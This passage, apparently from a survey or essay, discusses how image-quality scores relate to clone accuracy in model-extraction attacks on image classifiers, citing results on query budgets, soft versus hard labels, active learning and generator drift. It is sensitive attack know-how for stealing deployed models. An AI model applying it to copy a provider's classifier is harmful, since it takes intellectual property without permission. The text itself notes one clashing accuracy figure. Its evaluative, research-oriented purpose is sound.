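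They then had the victim label some of the images and continued training. With 5,000 hard labels, the clone's accuracy rose to 81.51%. (The text also gives 87% for this budget, which is hard to reconcile with the 84.22% reported for 10,000 queries.) With 200,000 queries, enough to relabel the entire set, it reached 87.86%, compared with about 93% for the victim. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the clone's accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.51% with 150,000.

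The images stayed the same, so the gains of about 7 and 15 points come from the labels and the additional training. Relabelling probably helps more on CIFAR-100 because, with a hundred classes, the generator is more likely to produce an image of the wrong class. In ordinary training, the classifier learns from an incorrect label for each such image, which the victim's label usually corrects.

Results from ordinary training therefore apply only partly to extraction. Recognisability should matter less, because the victim's labels correct most mismatches between prompt and picture. Diversity and quantity should matter about as much as before, because labels can't make up for kinds of image that the generator never produced. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, quantity mattered more than the victim's labels. A clone trained only on the 5,000 queries, without the initial training, reached 47.9%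 accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.6% for one trained on 200,000 images generated from the same prompts but not labelled by the victim.

Shafran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real images. A clone trained on the victim's hard labels was about as accurate as a classifier trained on the true labels. Soft labels raised accuracy by about 4 points when the attacker had little data, but did not help when it had plenty. Extraction with images from the victim distribution is therefore close to ordinary training, so a score that predicts accuracy in one should predict it in the other.

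Soft labels seem to work better than hard ones on synthetic images. With the same 5,000 queries, Shi and colleagues got 88.8% accuracy from soft labels on CIFAR-10, 7.3 points more than from hard ones, and the difference on CIFAR-100 was 11.8 points. Soft labels don't always help, though. When Wang and colleagues switched StolenLoRA's simpler variant to hard labels, accuracy on CUBS200 fell from 75.35% to 67.00% with the same backbone, but on Caltech256 with a different backbone it rose from 51.75% to 56.69%. They suggest hard labels may have kept the clone from fitting the synthetic images too closely.

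When the generator learns from the victim's outputs, an attack that works with soft labels can fail with hard ones. Zhuang and colleagues ran the method of Truong and colleagues on DomainNet with 2 million queries per class. With soft labels and exact pixel values, the clone reached 83.0% accuracy, close to the victim's 83.9%. Rounding the pixels to values that an ordinary image file can hold lowered the clone's accuracy to 72.0%, and also switching to hard labels lowered it to 18.5%. Rounding is invisible to the eye and should barely affect FID or recall, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points.

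Differences in labels and training also limit comparisons between papers. Shi and colleagues got their 47.9% from 5,000 queries with class-name prompts, hard labels and a ResNet-18 clone. Zhuang and colleagues measured 27.4% for Real Guidance with the same budget, type of prompt, labels and clone, and a CIFAR-10 victim of about the same accuracy, but they used different generator and training settings. That 20-point gap is nearly as large as Stealix's lead over Real Guidance, so pooling scores and accuracies from several papers would add more noise than evidence.

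Some attackers look for images that would score badly on prompt consistency. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, search Stable Diffusion's output for images that the victim classifies with the least certainty, then query the victim with small variations on them. They report 52.1% agreement after 2,000 queries to a house-number classifier, over 16% better than methods that train a generator from scratch. If uncertain images make the best queries, a score that rewards typical ones would mislead attackers and evaluators.

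The result doesn't establish that, because the rival generators start from noise and have little time to improve in 2,000 queries. The comparison mainly confirms that recognisable pictures beat noise when queries are few, as DFME's results in the FID table also do. The search also ranks images by the entropy of the victim's answer, but Thesia and Suthar assume a victim that returns only hard labels. Every image would then have zero entropy, and the search could not rank them. Showing that uncertainty helps would require a comparison with randomly chosen images from the same generator.

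## What image scores leave out

Precision, recall and FID only compare the query images with the victim's images. The clone's accuracy also depends on what the clone has yet to learn, the labels it receives, the number of queries, and what its network learned before the attack. Query sets with the same scores can therefore produce clones with very different accuracy, and a set with worse scores can produce a more accurate clone.

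### Disagreement and closeness to the boundary

A query teaches the clone little if the clone would already have given the victim's answer. Truong and colleagues measure disagreement with raw class scores, the numbers a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. If $v_c(x)$ and $s_c(x)$ are the victim's and the clone's scores for class $c$, then

$$\text{disagreement}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \lvert v_c(x) - s_c(x) \rvert$$

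Disagreement between the victim and the clone differs from closeness to the victim's decision boundary, though the two are easy to confuse. An image is close to the boundary if the victim's two most likely classes are nearly tied, regardless of the clone's output. The table shows three images sent to a victim that classifies foxes, dogs and cats, with disagreement computed from probabilities for simplicity.

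| Image | Victim (fox, dog, cat) | Clone (fox, dog, cat) | Disagreement | Gap between victim's top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.86 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 1.86 | 0.02 |

An image score computed without the clone can't track how much the clone still has to learn from an image. Suppose the clone classifies an obvious fox as a dog. The fox image lies far from the victim's decision boundary, but training on it corrects a serious mistake. Another image may lie almost on the boundary, yet the clone has nothing to learn from it. Once the clone has learned from the fox image, its disagreement with the victim shrinks, but the image's distance from the boundary and all its image scores stay the same.

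The main evidence that disagreement matters is the method of Truong and colleagues, whose clone reached 86.9% on CIFAR-10 in a rerun even though its queries had comparatively low label entropy. But the method's success depends on the conditions. Zhuang and colleagues got 87.4% with soft labels and 20 million queries, while Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, got only 59.1% with soft labels and 30 million queries. They had not rescaled the victim's data to the generator's range of pixel values, which may explain the gap.

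Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, propose a measure of closeness to the boundary. They add up the gap between the victim's highest and second-highest probabilities over all $n$ queries:

$$\text{boundary value} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(p_{(1)}(x_i) - p_{(2)}(x_i)\big)$$

A lower value means the queries lie closer to the boundary. They compared their method with an earlier one, EBFA, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and 10,000 images from each method. The sum grows with the number of images, so the values in the table are divided by 10,000.

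| Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| EBFA | 0.915 | 0.901 |
| SCME | 0.947 | 0.872 |

The augmentation in SCME blends two generated images pixel by pixel. It lowered the average gap from 0.947 to 0.872, so most queries probably still lay far from the boundary, but the average doesn't show how many lay near it. The figure would be nearly the same if 13% of the images were exactly on the boundary and the victim were completely certain about the other 87%. Because the gap is a difference in probability rather than a distance, an overconfident victim also makes the same images look farther from its boundary.

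Blended images look like double exposures rather than ordinary photographs, so blending would probably lower precision while making the images more useful for learning the victim's decision boundary. In the experiments of *SCME*, the clone was most accurate when the attack used both blending and a loss that pushes generated images apart. However, the paper's main results measure how often small image changes that fool the clone also fool the victim, rather than the clone's accuracy.

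### Choosing from one pool of images

Drawing every query from the same generator gives a cleaner test of informativeness. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, made 45,000 training images with Stable Diffusion and used them to attack three CIFAR-10 victims that returned hard labels. They chose queries at random in one version and by *active learning* in another, where the partly trained clone ranks the remaining images by how valuable they seem. The table gives clone accuracy.

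| Victim | 10,000 at random | 10,000 by active learning | All 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, trained from scratch | 73.0% | 76.6% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 73.7% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet | 70.5% | 75.4% | 73.8% |

Active learning raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points at the same budget. For both ResNet-34 victims, the 10,000 images it chose produced a better clone than the whole pool did. A subset can't cover more of the victim's images than the pool that contains it, so ranking the sets by coverage would put them in the wrong order.

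But the lead over the whole pool is only about 1.5 points, and these results are noisy. Against the pre-trained victim, accuracy with random queries fell from 72.0% to 69.0% as the budget grew from 5,000 to 20,000. At small budgets, active learning also lowered accuracy in three of six cases. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a clone trained on so few images can't yet identify the valuable ones.

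Adding slightly altered images, designed to correct the clone near its own decision boundary, lowered accuracy against the SimpleNet victim at all five budgets, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Results against the other two victims were mixed. So closeness to a boundary doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make an image useful.

Precision and recall can't predict a clone's accuracy without a measure of what the clone has learned. In the bound derived earlier, they govern how well agreement carries over from the queries to the victim's images, and disagreement on fresh queries is a separate term. A defender of the scores can argue that informativeness affects that separate term, because active learning helps the clone learn faster from the same distribution. That is a fair defence of the scores as descriptions of images.

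### Query sets that are too easy

The clone's performance on fresh queries can also mislead. Oliynyk and colleagues held back 5,000 images from each source and compared the clone's agreement with the victim on these images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. CINIC-10, the second source in the table, is a public collection covering the same subjects as CIFAR-10. The victim is the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and the query budget is 45,000.

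| Query images | Agreement on held-back queries | Agreement on the victim's test images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 77.9% | 89.6% |

An attacker who checked the clone on held-back queries would prefer the synthetic set, even though it produced a clone that was 12 points worse. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images are too simple and that attackers do better with data at least as complex as the victim's.

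Low recall would produce the same pattern, as it did for the road-sign clone trained only on daytime photographs. Without recall or coverage figures for the two sets, the comparison can't show whether simplicity or missing variety is the cause. It also compares photographs with generated images, which differ in more than complexity. This is weaker evidence against the scores than the active-learning result, and someone defending the scores could reasonably count it in their favour.

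### Crops of a single picture

*Knowledge distillation* trains one network on the outputs of another, usually to make a smaller version of a model that the developer already owns. In *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021), Asano and Saeed used crops of a single image as the training data, which they describe as distilling a thousand classes by extrapolating from that image.

No single picture shows a thousand kinds of object. Suppose the classifier recognises animals and the picture shows a street market. Crops of the picture would show striped awnings, piles of fruit and patches of stone. Few, if any, would fall inside a ball around a photograph of an animal, so precision and coverage would be close to zero. Nearest-neighbour recall might be higher, but only because the balls around widely scattered crops are large.

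The crops can still carry information about the classifier. If it gives a striped awning a probability of 0.2 for "zebra" and 0.1 for "tiger", a network trained on those outputs learns something about how the classifier responds to stripes. Many such crops together could teach the network a good deal about animals that don't appear in its training images. Low precision means that the images don't belong to the victim distribution, which doesn't by itself show that they are poor training material.

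How well such extrapolation works depends on the task. Liu and colleagues, who proposed label entropy, also trained clones on pure noise. The clone of a CIFAR-10 victim performed poorly, but the clone of a house-number classifier reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with the victim's 96.2%. For a classifier that sorts faces into eight groups by sex, smile and open mouth, the clone reached 70.6% and the victim 76.9%. Noise has almost no precision in any of these cases, so precision can't explain why it works so much better in two of them.

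Precision might follow clone accuracy if it were measured in the victim's own features. In Liu and colleagues' plots of those features, even the noise lay closer to the victim's data on house numbers than on CIFAR-10, but the plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and doesn't preserve distances. Measuring precision this way might also make it useful for the crops, since a striped awning may activate the features that respond to zebras. None of these experiments tested whether precision measured in the victim's features follows clone accuracy.

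### The same images with different labels

Stealix's search for prompts uses only the victim's top class, so its images are the same whether or not the victim also reveals its probabilities. In one experiment, Zhuang and colleagues trained clones on these images with either hard labels (the top class) or soft labels (the probabilities), and soft labels gave higher accuracy on all four datasets. Precision, recall, density, coverage and FID are identical for the two clones because these scores don't use the labels.

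With ten classes, a hard label carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so 5,000 of them carry at most about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. A soft label adds little information when the victim model's confidence is high, since a probability of 0.99 for "frog" is hardly more informative than the label "frog" alone.

The source of the labels can matter even more than their format. Zhuang and colleagues also used DA-Fusion, one of the rival methods, both with labels from the victim and with the classes that the generator was asked to draw. Recall depends on the images, not the labels, so one value applies to both versions.

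| Victim's data | Recall | Accuracy with victim's labels | Accuracy with intended classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.43 | 59.0% | 29.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.06 | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 26.7% | 18.9% |
| DomainNet | 0.24 | 28.4% | 17.9% |

On EuroSAT, the victim's labels made a difference of 29.1 points, while switching from DA-Fusion to Stealix, which had a recall of 0.49, added only 6.9 points. The generator probably often produced satellite images that didn't match the intended class, and the victim's labels could correct those errors.

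Label format may not affect all clones equally, so comparing query sets under the same kind of label may not show which set is better in general. Sets with many borderline images should gain more from soft labels than sets of typical examples. Attacks that train a generator on the victim's outputs depend even more on the format, and the method of Truong and colleagues did far worse with hard labels. A claim that one set of images is better than another should therefore name the label format.

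### More images from the same source

Scores that compare distributions don't measure the number of images, by design, but that number can affect how well an attack works. On PASCAL VOC, Stealix's clone outperformed the one trained on the victim's own photographs because it had more training images.

Oliynyk and colleagues measured the effect of the number of queries, using five budgets for each of three image sources. The table gives the accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-18 clone of the ResNet-34 victim, which was trained from scratch. The last column gives the expected coverage, calculated with the formula, for queries drawn from the victim distribution, with 10,000 real test images and $k = 5$.

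| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Stable Diffusion | Expected coverage of CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% | 0.97 |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% | 0.996 |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% | 0.9998 |

Coverage rises with the number of queries when there are few of them. Between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, it rises from 0.38 to 0.97, and accuracy rises by almost 10 points. Coverage can barely increase after that, but accuracy gains another 1.9 points between 20,000 and 45,000 queries. Precision would stay about the same in every row of the CIFAR-10 column.

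The table supports the case for resemblance and coverage. The three sources rank in the same order at every budget, and at these budgets more images did not make up for the wrong distribution. The clone learned about as much from 1,000 of the victim's own training images as from 5,000 CINIC-10 images, and more than it learned from 45,000 synthetic images.

Equal budgets are a sensible rule for comparing image sources. On the three datasets where Zhuang and colleagues had enough real images to use 500 per class, the real images beat Stealix's synthetic ones by 26 to 30 points. The same would probably happen on PASCAL VOC if the synthetic set were cut to the size of the real one. An equal-budget comparison shows which source has better images, but the attack's result also depends on how many images each source can supply, and a generator has the advantage of being able to make more.

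### What the clone knew beforehand

A clone can start with random weights or with weights pre-trained on a large public dataset. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as queries, Oliynyk and colleagues got 50.4% accuracy from SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch, and 82.3% from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. With 45,000 queries, the gap shrank from 32 percentage points to 5. The two clones also differ in architecture, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from pre-training. Image scores can't reflect the gap, whatever its cause, because they measure only the images.

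Pre-training can also make a clone more accurate than its victim. A pre-trained ResNet-34 clone reached 96.7% accuracy after 45,000 queries, while its victim, the same network trained from scratch, reached 93.6%. Calculated from the published figures, the clone gave the true class on about 71% of the test images that the victim got wrong. The queries were the same kind of data that the victim was trained on, so the victim's labels for them were probably almost all correct, and the clone had already been pre-trained on ImageNet. The clone's agreement with the victim, 93.5%, is a better measure of the copy's quality than its accuracy.

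### How good the victim is

The victim also matters, even when all the victims were trained on the same data. The three victims in the next table were all trained on CIFAR-10, so a given query set has the same precision and recall for each of them in a public feature space. The last three columns give agreement after 45,000 queries.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Synthetic images it puts in the intended class | Pre-trained ResNet-18 clone, CIFAR-10 queries | Same clone, synthetic queries | SimpleNet clone from scratch, synthetic queries |
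|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 91.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 77.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.1% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |

The most accurate victim was the easiest to copy with real queries but the hardest with synthetic ones. With synthetic queries, the clone trained from scratch did 17 points worse against it than against the other two victims. The third column is in effect an average prompt consistency. It was highest for this same victim, so it doesn't indicate how well an attack will do against different victims. It is meant for comparing prompts for one victim, and this result doesn't count against that use.

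Oliynyk and colleagues explain the pattern for real queries by splitting agreement into two parts. If the victim's accuracy is $a$, and the clone agrees with it on a share $g$ of the images it gets right and a share $b$ of those it gets wrong, then

$$\text{agreement} = a\,g + (1-a)\,b$$

For a ResNet-34 clone of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, $g$ is 98.4% and $b$ only 21.1%. Clones copy correct answers much more easily than mistakes, so a victim with fewer mistakes tends to be easier to copy. Agreement can still exceed the victim's accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues call a limit, because a clone that repeated every answer would reach 100%. In their own data, one clone has 91.95% agreement with a victim whose accuracy is 91.76%.

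An evaluator can remove much of this effect by training the same clone on the same number of the victim's own images and reporting both results. Against the pre-trained victim, the ResNet-18 clone reached 74.0% agreement with synthetic queries and 95.4% with real ones, so using synthetic images lowered agreement by about 21 points. Against the SimpleNet victim, it lowered agreement by about 13. The gap still depends on the victim, so it may help to measure precision and recall in each victim's own features. If the pre-trained victim's features separate synthetic images from real ones more sharply, the scores could explain why its clones are poor.

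### A generator that keeps changing

All the scores described so far assume one fixed set of images, but a generator that trains alongside the clone keeps changing its output.

Suppose the victim distribution has ten equally common kinds of image, and the generator produces five of them during the first half of the attack and the other five during the second half. Images sampled from the generator at the end have a recall of 0.5, but all the queries together have a recall of 1. Neither figure necessarily reflects how much the clone has retained. If training on the later images has overwritten what the clone learned from the earlier ones, it may behave like a clone that saw only five kinds.

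Nguyen and colleagues show that such a clone's accuracy can vary widely during an attack. They ran an earlier method, DisGUIDE, against a CIFAR-10 victim and tested the clone throughout. It was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. The first figure is a sharp dip, since they report an average of 73.4% for that quarter of the attack. An attacker without the victim's images couldn't detect the dip and might stop there.

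They attribute the swings to shifts in the generated images and propose a generator that keeps what its successful images have in common from one round to the next. Over the last quarter of the attack, their clone averaged 83.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.35 points, against 80.9% ± 0.73 for DisGUIDE. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they don't report how far the images moved, and training with large steps can also make a network's accuracy swing, even on fixed data. FID is well suited to measuring such shifts, so computing it between batches from successive rounds would test the explanation directly.

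Drift is partly a sampling problem. An evaluator can save images at regular intervals, then score each batch separately and all the batches together. If the pooled recall is high and the recall of each batch is low, the clone's accuracy depends on how much it retains from earlier batches. Both methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared keep up to a million earlier queries, a tenth of the 10 million sent to the CIFAR-10 victim, and train on them again. A mixture of the stored and newest images, in the proportions used for training, is therefore the best match for the clone's training data. Attacks such as Stealix avoid this problem because they collect all their images first and then train the final clone on the whole set.
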